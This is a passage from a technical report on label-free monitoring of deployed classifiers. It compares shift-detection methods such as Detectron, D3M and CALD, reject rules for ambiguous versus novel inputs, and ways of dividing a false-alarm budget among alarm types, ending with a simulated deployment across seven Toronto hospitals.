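4. In deployment, track Fₜ, the share of inputs flagged so far, and raise an alarm when

Fₜ − b − margins > h + ε.

Here ε is the tolerance, and the margins allow for sampling error in all three shares. The margin for Fₜ comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can check the result at any time.

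Suppose the estimator flags 10% of the labelled examples, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. After a shift, it flags 18% of inputs. Ignoring the margins, the estimated share of correctly flagged inputs is 18% − 2% = 16%, eight points above the original 8%. The monitor raises an alarm if the tolerance is below eight points.

The monitor is guaranteed to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment below a chosen limit only if the share of wrongly flagged inputs, averaged over the deployment so far, never exceeds b. In the example, the extra eight points might be blurry images that the estimator flags but the classifier classifies correctly. The share of wrongly flagged inputs would then have risen from 2% to 10%, and the alarm would be false. The operator sees 18% whether the extra flags are right or wrong. The guarantee avoids the problem of the two worlds by assuming that this rise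 in wrong flags does not occur.

Amoukou and colleagues used true labels to check the assumption, which held for about half of the shifts they tested. In the other half, the excess was often less than one percentage point, too small to cause many false alarms. An operator without labels can't repeat this check, but can subtract an allowance for the excess from the left-hand side of the rule, which slows detection.

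### How well the error estimator worked

In the largest experiment, Amoukou and colleagues trained random forests on four tabular datasets. They removed most or all of one subgroup from the training data, such as people above the median age, and then gradually reintroduced it in deployment. This produced 7,273 shifts. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that directly used the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

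These figures are not fully comparable because each method defined harm differently. With true labels, 2,971 of the shifts counted as harmful if harm meant a rise in the share of high errors, but only 1,218 did if it meant a rise in the average error.

A second experiment used US census data. The researchers trained a classifier in each state on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to years up to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% when the predicted errors were used directly. Only 1.9% of the monitor's alarms were false, and it took about 430 observations on average to detect a shift. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, because the tolerance was zero and any rise in error counted as harmful.

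The first experiment suits the method because the researchers removed the subgroup only from the first model's training data, so the error estimator could still learn from labelled examples of it. The experiment resembles the longer nights more than the snow. If nobody has labelled any snowy signs, the estimator has to extrapolate, as the classifier does.

### Measuring how easily a model can be contradicted

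Other methods assume that a model is likely to fail on inputs where its training data do not determine the answer. In 2023, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan built a monitor called Detectron on this idea. It trains new classifiers to perform well on the original training data while contradicting the deployed model on a new batch of inputs. The new classifiers can disagree more freely on unfamiliar inputs, because the training labels largely fix their predictions on familiar ones. Detectron raises an alarm if they disagree with the deployed model more on the new batch than on batches of familiar inputs.

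A high disagreement rate means classifiers that agree on the training data can give many different answers on the new batch. For the snowy signs, a high rate would confirm that the error could be anywhere in a wide range, but it wouldn't show where.

The result also depends on what kinds of rule the new classifiers can use. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the training data run from 0 to 10, and the correct label is "yes" above 5 and "no" below. The deployed model has learned this rule exactly. The new inputs lie between 15 and 20, and the rule still holds, so the shift is harmless. If the new classifiers can use only a single cut-off, any classifier that fits the training data must place it near 5, so it agrees with the deployed model on every new input. If they can use two cut-offs, a classifier can answer "yes" from 5 to 12 and "no" elsewhere. This classifier fits the training data perfectly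 but contradicts the deployed model on every new input, which triggers a false alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a two-dimensional drawing. They also compared Detectron with their own monitor on a health survey. On batches of 2,000 to 8,593 people, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 40% to 74%, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. However, Detectron also raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests on batches of 100 people with no shift. A correctly calibrated test should rarely do that, so this setup probably did not suit Detectron, and the comparison may overstate how often it raises false alarms elsewhere.

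### D3M: sampling the disagreement

Detectron has to keep the training data and train new classifiers for each batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a three-stage method that avoids both by sampling alternative predictions from a single model.

1. **Train.** Give the classifier a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over logits for each input instead of a single set of logits. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
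2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of familiar inputs, for which no labels are needed. For each input, draw logits from its distribution, turn them into probabilities after dividing by a constant called the temperature, and draw a class. Compute the share of inputs for which the drawn class differs from the model's prediction. Repeat this many times and keep the largest share, φ. Do the same for many batches to obtain a reference set of φ values.
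3. **Deploy.** Compute φ for a batch of new inputs in the same way. Raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the reference set, for instance the top 10%.

D3M draws the class for each input separately, so the average disagreement rate is the average probability that the sampling gives to classes other than the predicted one. The statistic φ is therefore close to a batch average of one minus MSP, computed on softened probabilities, with some extra noise from taking the largest of many draws. It probably shares MSP's main weakness, which is that high-confidence errors barely affect it.

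D3M detected harmful shifts about as often as Detectron. With batches of 50 inputs and a 10% false-alarm rate, D3M detected the shift in 69% of tests on heart-disease records from different hospitals, 74% on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and 99% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Detectron's figures were 82%, 83% and 96%. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart-disease records.

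The evidence on benign shift comes from a large set of hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while several of the other methods raised more. This result is encouraging but covers only one hospital dataset and one kind of gradual change.

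### When D3M stays silent

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that handles two-class problems and searches every acceptable alternative model instead of sampling some of them. A model is acceptable if its error in training conditions is no higher than the deployed model's. Let d_P be the highest rate at which any acceptable model disagrees with the deployed one under the training distribution P, and let d_Q be the highest such rate under the deployment distribution Q. The idealised monitor raises an alarm when d_Q appears to exceed d_P.

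D3M should not raise an alarm if no acceptable model disagrees with the deployed one more often under Q than under P. In that case, d_Q can't exceed d_P, and the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

This condition depends on disagreement between models, so it can be met even when the deployed model is accurate. In the example with two cut-offs, the deployed model is still perfectly accurate, but an acceptable model contradicts it on every new input. Under the theory, the shift therefore counts as "deteriorating" and should raise an alarm. Under the definition used in this report, the shift is benign, so the alarm would be false.

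Nguyen and colleagues try to connect disagreement to accuracy with a lemma. It states that accuracy has fallen if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + e), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation between P and Q and e is the model's original error. But no real shift can meet this condition, so the lemma gives no assurance that an alarm means accuracy has fallen. The rise in disagreement is the change in probability of the set of inputs on which the two models differ, so it can't exceed the total variation, which is at most κ.

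With enough data, the idealised monitor will detect any shift that more than doubles the error, provided that labels depend on inputs as before and the correct labelling rule is among the acceptable models. The correct rule disagrees with the deployed model exactly where that model is wrong, so d_Q is at least the new error rate. Under P, two acceptable models can disagree at no more than twice the original error rate, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ.

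Smaller rises in error can leave d_Q no higher than d_P. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate then stays roughly as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. For the traffic-sign classifier, whose original error was 5.1%, detection is guaranteed only from an error of 10.2%, so the monitor could miss the rise to 8.9% when the nights lengthen. A more accurate original model narrows the range of rises that the monitor could miss.

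### CALD step by step

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) applies the same idea to models that aren't trained for a particular task. It comes from *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen et al., 2026), whose rule for separating harm from sampling noise appeared in the first section. Viet Nguyen is also the first author of the D3M paper.

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a model for tabular data, pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a labelled table and some new rows, and predicts the labels of the new rows without further training. Detectron requires retraining a task-specific model, but a PFN has none because it uses the same weights for every task. CALD instead adjusts the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns features into predictions, and discards the changes after each test.

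The method needs an anchor set, which is a fixed set of labelled examples from familiar conditions that are not in the input table.

1. Take a batch of familiar inputs and record the model's predictions for them. The experiments used 128 inputs per batch.
2. Fine-tune the decoder for 50 steps to keep the anchors correct while moving away from the recorded predictions on the batch.
3. Record the final loss on the anchors, λ, and restore the original decoder.
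4. Repeat this with other familiar batches, 50 in the experiments, to obtain a reference set of λ values.
5. In deployment, do the same with a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if its λ falls in the lowest α of the reference set.

The fine-tuning minimises a joint loss,

L = L_anchor + β L_batch,

with β = 1. L_anchor is the ordinary cross-entropy on the anchors' true labels. For each input in the batch, L_batch averages −ln q(c) over every class c except the one the model originally predicted, where q(c) is the current probability of class c. With two classes and a confidence of 0.9 in the original prediction, L_batch is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If that confidence falls to 0.5, L_batch falls to 0.69. Reducing L_batch therefore pushes the model to contradict itself.

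### Why a low anchor loss is a warning

It may seem odd that CALD raises an alarm when the loss on correctly labelled examples is unusually low. The reason is that fine-tuning on a familiar batch interferes with the anchors, while fine-tuning on an unfamiliar one interferes less. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss and g_b the gradient of the batch loss. A small step with learning rate η changes the anchor loss by about

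−η(‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_b).

A familiar batch contains inputs much like the anchors. Making the model less confident that one patient has diabetes also makes it less confident about similar patients among the anchors, which makes those anchors harder to classify correctly. The two gradients point in partly opposite directions, so g_a · g_b is negative. If ‖g_a‖² is 1 and g_a · g_b is −0.6, each step reduces the anchor loss by only 40% as much as it would without the batch. If the batch is very different from the anchors, g_a · g_b is close to zero and the anchor loss falls at nearly its full speed. After 50 steps, the difference can be large enough to detect.

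Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss is lower on average for sufficiently extreme shifts. The proof requires the features of the new inputs to be nearly perpendicular to those of the anchors, but none of the ten datasets they checked met this condition. They therefore measured the gradients directly and found that g_a · g_b was less negative under shift on nine of the ten. This result supports the explanation, but it doesn't guarantee detection of the moderate shifts that operators are likely to encounter.

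The guarantee against false alarms is stronger. If the new batch comes from the same distribution as the K reference batches, the chance of an alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1).

The proof uses the fact that the new λ is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 values. With α = 5% and K = 50, the bound is about 7%.

The bound covers only batches without any shift, so it doesn't limit alarms for benign shifts. It also applies to each batch separately, so an operator who tests one batch a day could get about two false alarms a month. Amoukou and colleagues' limit instead covers the whole deployment, if their assumption holds.

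### Seven benign shifts and seven harmful ones

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. Seven of the datasets were ordinary tables, and the other seven contained images or text that pretrained networks had converted into features. Seven of the shifts counted as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, and the rest counted as benign.

The table compares CALD with six of the 15 other methods in the study. MMD and H-divergence are two-sample tests, and GradOrth scores inputs by their gradients. The first two columns give unweighted averages over seven datasets each. The last two show how often each method raised no alarm on two of the benign datasets.

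| Method | Detected harmful shifts | Silent on benign shifts | Silent on Bank Marketing | Silent on Diabetes Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95% | 45% | 0% | 64% |
| Mahalanobis | 64% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| H-divergence | 89% | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% | 2% | 77% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% | 2% | 8% |
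| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% | 0% | 0% |

The nearest-neighbour score and the two-sample tests detected most harmful shifts but also raised alarms for most benign ones, so their alarms are weak evidence of harm. Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms almost as often and missed more of the harmful shifts.

CALD with TabICL has the best combination of the two averages, but its advantage over MSP depends on one dataset. The two methods detected harmful shifts equally often, and CALD did better on benign shifts only because of Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. MSP always raised an alarm on that dataset, while CALD never did. On the other six benign datasets, MSP raised no alarm 52% of the time and CALD 50%.

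CALD's detection rate also depends on the choice of PFN. On Camelyon17, it detected the harmful shift in 19% of tests with TabPFN and 100% with TabICL. On Waterbirds, where the mix of birds and backgrounds changes, the rates were 46% and 99%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's decoder, which is about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to learn the necessary disagreement.

The published figures may also be optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each dataset partly using data they knew to be shifted. An operator doesn't have such data in advance, and the 7% bound doesn't cover choosing the rate this way. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fixed learning rate gives similar results on average. But with one fixed rate, TabPFN's anchor losses on CIFAR-10 hardly differed between shifted and unshifted batches, although CALD detected every shift on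 CIFAR-10 with the rate chosen for that dataset.

CALD raised false alarms on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission with both PFNs. The Bank Marketing alarms are borderline, since accuracy fell by 4.4 points and a slightly stricter cut-off would have made them correct. The Diabetes Readmission alarms are clearer errors, because accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

### Why the false alarms remain

Nguyen and colleagues explain these false alarms with a lemma that restates the first section's identity: harm depends only on how much probability moves onto M, the set of inputs the model gets wrong. But CALD's λ depends on gradients from every input in the batch, so it can respond to a shift even when no more probability moves onto M.

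For an accurate model, M is small, so a benign shift can be large. CALD might well raise an alarm for a benign shift like the cloudy season in the traffic-sign example. On Diabetes Readmission, the nearest-neighbour score, Mahalanobis distance and MMD all separated shifted from unshifted batches perfectly (AUROC 1.000), so the inputs had clearly changed.

The gradients had changed too. With TabPFN on Diabetes Readmission, the anchor and batch gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions for familiar batches (a cosine of −1.000) and almost opposite directions for shifted ones (−0.973). The batch gradient's squared length was also 58% smaller for shifted batches. Together these changes reduced the interference with the anchors, and λ fell as it would under a harmful shift.

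Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on features can't track harm perfectly. The lemma alone does not prove this, because a monitor given M could watch for movement into it. Labelled data show which familiar inputs belong to M, and the error estimator of Amoukou and colleagues is in effect an attempt to learn that set. For unfamiliar inputs, membership of M depends on the missing labels, so the problem of the two worlds returns.

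Nguyen and colleagues also propose a second check, which estimates the fall in accuracy by subtracting the average MSP on the new batch from the average probability the model gives to the anchors' correct labels. If these are 0.82 and 0.90, the estimated fall is eight percentage points. CALD would then raise an alarm only if λ was unusually low and the estimated fall exceeded a threshold. Requiring both conditions can't add false alarms, but it can suppress true ones. The estimate is accurate only if the model's confidence still matches its accuracy after the shift, and nobody can verify that without labels.

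### Changes that remain out of reach

The most basic limit of these methods is that they cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. When the road authority in the earlier example redefined a sign, the images and the model's predictions stayed the same. CALD would therefore raise an alarm with a probability of at most 7% per batch, the same as if the rule had not changed. D3M and the error estimator would do no better, and a larger batch would not help any of the three.

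Nguyen and colleagues list several other changes outside CALD's scope. They did not test it on pure label shift, where classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class look the same. They also did not test it on new classes. CALD may detect a new class that produces unusual features but could miss one that resembles a known class, as dogs resembled cats in the earlier experiment. An attacker can choose inputs that break the assumptions behind the calibration. A simple check of the data before it reaches the model is a better way to catch missing columns or wrong units.

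A few labels are enough to detect some of these changes. The redefined sign appears in one image in 20, so a random sample of 60 images has a 95% chance of including it at least once. An annotator who knows the new rule would immediately see that the classifier's answer was wrong. An operator who relies on a monitor without labels should therefore still check a small random sample regularly, even when the monitor raises no alarm.

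## Setting separate thresholds and alarm types

Engineers should design each alarm for the person who can act on it. If a monitor raises the same alarm for every problem, the recipient has to work out whether to check one image, inspect the equipment or withdraw the model. Engineers can instead give each kind of problem its own alarm, but they need a way to tell the problems apart and a threshold for each.

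### Ambiguous inputs and distant ones

Chow's rule rejects an input when no class is probable enough. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson added a separate test for inputs that resemble no class at all. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, distinguish the two as ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fit several classes, and distance rejection, for outliers. Let P(i | x) be the probability of class i given input x, and f(x) the density of the training data at x, with all classes pooled. The system applies

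ambiguity rejection if maxᵢ P(i | x) ≤ 1 − C_r,

distance rejection if f(x) < C_D,

where C_r is the cost of rejecting an input and C_D is a density the engineer chooses.

Neither test can replace the other. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1, C_r is 0.3, and C_D is 0.02.

| Input x | Top-class probability | Density f(x) | Outcome |
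|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.054 | Ambiguity rejection |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 8 | above 0.9999 | 0.000000003 | Distance rejection |

The input at 8 gets the highest top-class probability of the three because that probability only compares the classes with each other. The input is far more likely under the class centred at 2 than under the class centred at −2, even though neither would plausibly produce it.

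In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues call the second kind "novelty rejection", as does *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). They attribute ambiguity to classes that overlap in the measured features, or to a model too simple to follow the true boundary. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. They attribute novel inputs to gaps in the training set, broken sensors, deliberate attacks or drift. An ambiguous case therefore calls for a second opinion or a better measurement, while a novel one may call for new training data or a repair.

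Two alarm types may not be enough. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) used training data from only two converters, a fresh one and one aged to the legal emission limit. Data from intermediate converters would have required long and expensive ageing runs on engine benches. Distance rejection would report a half-worn converter as unknown because it resembles neither reference, although it is still legal. A converter worn past the limit would also be unknown, but it needs replacing.

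Boatas and colleagues therefore defined separate regions for "unknown but good" converters and for those worse than the aged reference. Together with fresh, aged, ambiguous and otherwise unknown, these gave six possible outcomes. They had not yet measured the false-alarm rates, so the example illustrates the design but does not show that it works. The design also relied on knowing the direction in which converters age, and such knowledge is seldom available for objects that are new to a camera system.

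### Putting a price on both risks

C_r is a cost but C_D is a density, which makes the two thresholds hard to compare. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, and Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, both derive a single rule that covers the two risks. Let q be the probability that an input is novel, and p the probability of the top class if it is not. A wrong answer on a known input costs 1, and any answer on a novel input costs c_n. The expected cost of answering is

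q c_n + (1 − q)(1 − p),

and the classifier should abstain when this exceeds the abstention cost c. If q is zero, this is Chow's rule.

Franc and colleagues also let the cost of abstaining differ between known inputs (c_k) and novel ones (c_v). Their classifier abstains when

(1 − p) + (c_n − c_v) q / (1 − q) > c_k.

Setting both abstention costs to c and multiplying by 1 − q gives the simpler rule above. The table applies it to four inputs, with c = 0.1 and c_n = 1.

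| q | p | Cost from novelty | Cost from ambiguity | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.127 | Abstain |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.198 | 0.208 | Abstain |
| 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.107 | Abstain |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.040 | Answer |

The classifier abstains on both of the first two inputs, but they should raise different alarms. Novelty accounts for 79% of the first input's expected loss, so its alarm should report a probable new class. Ambiguity accounts for 95% of the second input's expected loss, so its alarm should report an uncertain case among known classes. Under Chow's rule alone, the classifier would have answered the first input, since its highest class probability of 0.97 is above the 0.9 threshold.

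The third input would pass two separate tests that each allowed a loss of 0.1, because only the sum of its two losses is too high. The best rule therefore uses one threshold on the total loss to decide whether to abstain, and uses the two parts to decide which alarm to raise. Separate thresholds on the two scores only approximate this rule.

The difficulty is in estimating q. It depends on how often novel inputs arrive as well as on what the input looks like. If π is the share of novel inputs and g is the density of novel inputs at x divided by that of known ones, then

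q / (1 − q) = g π / (1 − π).

For an image with g = 10 and p = 0.97, if 1% of inputs are novel, q is 0.092, the expected loss is 0.119 and the classifier should abstain. If 0.1% are novel, q is 0.010 and it should answer. Nobody knows π exactly in deployment, and computing g requires the density of inputs that nobody has collected. Narasimhan and colleagues propose either substituting existing novelty scores for the density ratio or estimating the ratio from an unlabelled sample that mixes known and novel inputs.

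They also prove that maximum softmax probability (MSP) cannot fill the gap and that relying on it can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. Suppose an image has a 50% chance of showing a new class, a 48% chance of showing a cat and a 2% chance of showing a truck. A classifier trained only on cats and trucks divides the last two figures by their sum, which gives "cat" a confidence of 96%. That confidence would still be 96% if the chance of a new class were 1% or 99%, as long as the ratio of cat to truck stayed the same.

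### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme that needs no probabilities in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their system computes a novelty score and a confidence score for each input and answers only if each score passes its own threshold. They reason that each research community has already produced good scores for its own task, and that combining the two scores into one number wastes some of that work.

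They grade such a system on a mix of familiar and foreign images. Precision is the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the share of all familiar images that are accepted and correctly classified, so it cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and DS-F1 ("double scoring") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. If a system receives 1,000 familiar and 500 foreign images and accepts 700 correctly classified, 30 misclassified and 70 foreign ones, precision is 87.5%, recall is 70% and F1 is 77.8%.

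DS-AURC adapts the area under the risk-coverage curve. Many pairs of thresholds can accept the same share of familiar images, so it uses the pair with the lowest error rate at each level of coverage and averages those rates, counting accepted foreign images as errors.

Li and colleagues used MSP for confidence and tried many novelty scores alongside it. They call foreign images "near" if they resemble the known classes and "far" if they look quite different, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on photographs. In the table, each "two scores" figure comes from the novelty score that did best on that measure.

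| Network and familiar images | Foreign images | F1, MSP alone | DS-F1, two scores | AURC, MSP alone | DS-AURC, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 67.4% | 67.7% | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 57.0% | 59.2% | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 70.6% | 70.7% | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 79.1% | 79.6% | 0.098 | 0.077 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Near | 75.4% | 76.8% | 0.168 | 0.146 |
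| DINOv3, ImageNet | Far | 84.4% | 85.3% | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On the first two networks, the second score reduced the area by 15% and 21% for far images but only by 3% and 6% for near ones. Li and colleagues conclude that current novelty scores add little when new classes resemble known ones. Their results for DINOv3, a newer and stronger network, partly contradict this, because the area fell by 13% for near images and F1 rose slightly more for them than for far ones. Better features may therefore make a second score more useful in the difficult cases.

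For near images on CIFAR-100, changing how the classifier was trained raised F1 more than adding any second score. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, combines heavier image augmentation, a search for flat minima, and averaging of the network's weights over training. It raised F1 with MSP alone from 67.4% to 70.7%, largely by making the classifier more accurate.

### Why two thresholds always look better

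These comparisons favour two scores by construction, because both measures use the thresholds that perform best on the same images used for evaluation. The possible pairs include those with one threshold set so low that every image passes, which reproduces the single-score system. Two scores can therefore never do worse than one, even if the second is a random number. Li and colleagues prove this property and present it as an advantage of the measures. For an operator it is a drawback, because some of the gain may be due to chance. Picking the best of many novelty scores, as in the table above, adds to this bias.

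It is fairer to choose the thresholds on one set of images and test them on another. Li and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, then tested them with handwritten digits. Their novelty score was ReAct, which limits unusually strong activations before scoring an input.

| Scores | F1 with thresholds from validation images | F1 with the best thresholds for the test images |
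|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct alone | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Adding the second score still improved performance by 1.1 points over the better single score. But poorly placed thresholds lowered the double system's performance by 5.9 points, and ReAct alone with the right threshold would have outperformed the two scores together with the wrong thresholds. The best MSP threshold was 0.93 on the validation images and 0.37 on the test images. An engineer may gain more from finding representative foreign examples for validation than from adding another score. Li and colleagues suggest generating such examples artificially, but they have not tested the idea.

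Results from Franc and colleagues also suggest that adding a second score brings modest gains, mostly in detecting novelty rather than errors. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, combining MSP with nearest-neighbour distance gave an AUROC of 0.896 for novelty, the same as the distance alone and better than MSP's 0.871. When the system accepted 80% of familiar images, the error rate among the accepted images was 0.65%, compared with 0.68% for MSP alone.

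### Four alarms and their responses

A single input can trigger two types of alarm, one for an uncertain known case and one for a probable new class. Batches and streams add two more, for changed conditions and falling accuracy, which a monitor can detect separately. The table shows a scheme that combines all four.

| Alarm | Trigger | Evidence to show | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain known case | Answering costs too much, mainly through ambiguity | The likeliest classes and their probabilities | A person decides the case |
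| Probable new class | Answering costs too much, mainly through novelty | The nearest training examples and any similar recent alarms | A person sets the input aside; developers label any group of similar inputs |
| Changed conditions, accuracy intact | A batch test detects a shift, and labelled checks keep the error within tolerance | When the shift began and which sites or devices it affects | A technician checks the equipment; developers update reference data and thresholds |
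| Falling accuracy | The lower bound on the error exceeds the tolerance | Labelled errors, sorted by class and subgroup | People or an earlier model take over while developers find the cause |

*TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, similarly recommends that hospitals monitor both data drift and performance drift, use proxies such as confidence when labels are late, and run periodic checks on newly collected cases. The chest X-ray classifier that Kore and colleagues studied supports having the third alarm, since its measured performance hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived.

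"Accuracy intact" needs positive evidence, because the absence of a falling-accuracy alarm may only mean that few labels have arrived. Suppose an operator labels 60 recent images and finds three errors. The observed error rate of 5% looks normal, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Until more labels arrive, the alarm should show that conditions have changed and accuracy is unknown, and the operator should first label a larger sample.

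The order of the tests also matters. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that an input can be both novel and close to a boundary between classes. A system that rejects whatever either test flags will reject this input without preserving the reason. The cost rule resolves such cases by comparing the two parts of the cost. Where the parts are nearly equal, as for the third input in the cost table, the alarm should show both reasons.

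Batch test results should also affect how the system raises alarms for single inputs. If a new lamp makes the novelty score flag hundreds of good parts while the batch test detects a shift, the system can send the technician one alarm about changed conditions and attach the individual cases to it. It should still flag separately any part whose score stands out from the others under the new lamp, or the technician could miss a real defect among the grouped cases.

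Some maintenance should start before any alarm. The 2024 paper *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends coordinating preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive approaches, since each has limitations. A hospital that plans to replace a scanner can collect labelled images from the new one before it goes into service.

### Sharing a false-alarm budget

Four types of alarm, each with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, would raise too many false alarms to handle. On 1,000 ordinary images a day, the two alarms for single inputs would produce up to 100 flags, and a daily batch test would add about 18 false alarms a year. The operator should start from the number of alarms people can handle and divide that number among the four types. If people can review 30 images a day, the division might look like this.

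| Alarm | Allowance | Result in unchanged conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain known case | 2% of images | 20 a day |
| Probable new class | 1% of images | 10 a day |
| Changed conditions | 1% per weekly test | One about every two years |
| Falling accuracy | 5% over the whole deployment | A 1 in 20 chance of ever having one |

The allowances have different units because the alarms have different consequences. An unnecessary review takes a minute, while withdrawing a sound model could disrupt a hospital for weeks. Allowances with the same unit can be added, so the two alarms for single inputs together flag at most 3% of images, and fewer if some images trigger both. Adding the allowances for the batch alarms likewise gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one false batch alarm, even if the tests use the same data.

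The allowance for uncertain cases is a limit on workload. With an abstention cost of 0.1, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the classifier may be right in most of the cases it refers. Counting all those reviews as false alarms would push the operator towards too lenient a threshold.

The operator can divide the 30 reviews by comparing what a few more would achieve under each alarm. Suppose five extra reviews a day for uncertain cases would catch two more errors, each costing 1. Five extra reviews a day for new classes would catch one more novel input every ten days, but missing one costs 50. The average daily benefit is 2 for uncertain cases and 5 for new classes, so the extra reviews should go to new classes. The operator should keep moving reviews until a few more would add about the same benefit under either alarm. The cost rule does this automatically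 if its estimates of p and q are accurate, because it compares both risks with the same abstention cost.

Operators who can't express these harms in common units can set limits instead. In another formulation by Franc and colleagues, the operator sets a minimum share of known inputs that the system must answer and a maximum share of novel inputs that it may answer. The system then minimises errors among the known inputs it answers. The first limit caps the share of known inputs that the two alarms can flag between them. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score is again a weighted sum of the chance of error and the density ratio, so the choice of weight determines how that share is divided between the alarms.

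They illustrate this with three overlapping classes on a line and a narrow cluster of novel inputs centred on one of them. The system had to answer at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The best possible novelty score met both limits with an error rate of 15.7%, and the best weighted sum reduced this to 13.3%. The best possible error score could not meet both limits at any threshold. These figures assume exact knowledge of the distributions, which no operator has.

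However the allowance is divided, the thresholds have to come from data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the simplest method, ranking examples by score and rejecting a fixed fraction. With a 1% allowance, the threshold depends on the ten most extreme images in a validation set of 1,000, or on a single image in a set of 100. Small allowances therefore need large validation sets. The operator should also measure the combined rate on images not used to set the thresholds.

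### When the alarm type is wrong

A system must infer the type of a problem from features that the problem may have corrupted. Suppose that, of 1,000 images one day, 10 show a new class, 100 show known objects under a new lamp and the rest are ordinary. A novelty score flags 80% of the first group, 30% of the second and 1% of the third. Of the roughly 47 alarms labelled "probable new class", only 8 would be correct, even though the score itself is reasonably good.

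The opposite mistake occurs when a new class looks familiar to the network, as the dogs did in the earlier experiment. Neither score then raises an alarm, so dividing alarms into types cannot help.

Recipients should therefore treat an alarm's type as provisional and be able to correct it. If an inspector changes an alarm from "new class" to "changed conditions", the case goes to someone who can act on it. Logging these corrections also gives developers labelled examples for measuring how often each type is right.

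Each extra alarm type adds work, even if it is accurate, because it needs a threshold, a written procedure and someone trained to respond. Le Capitaine and Frélicot advise using as few thresholds as possible unless more of them improve performance, since practitioners have to tune them. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds for different classes can help when confidence is less reliable for some classes than for others, but they require more data. With ten classes, the two alarms for single inputs would need 20 thresholds.

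Separate alarms make sense when they lead to different actions. A small factory where the same inspector pulls every flagged part, whatever the reason, can merge the uncertain and novel cases into one alarm and record the reason as a note. The experiments by Li and Franc and their colleagues measured scores on stored images without operators, so they did not test whether people respond better to several types of alarm than to one.

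### A simulated deployment in seven hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed clinical evidence. It used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The researchers trained a model on data up to 2018 to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then replayed the later records as if the model were in use.

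Subasri and colleagues used a monitor that needed no labels. It applied a two-sample test to the model's output probabilities to compare recent patients with earlier ones, using a moving window of 14 days. In the four-part scheme, this is an alarm for changed conditions. The researchers then used the recorded deaths to judge whether each detected shift had done harm.

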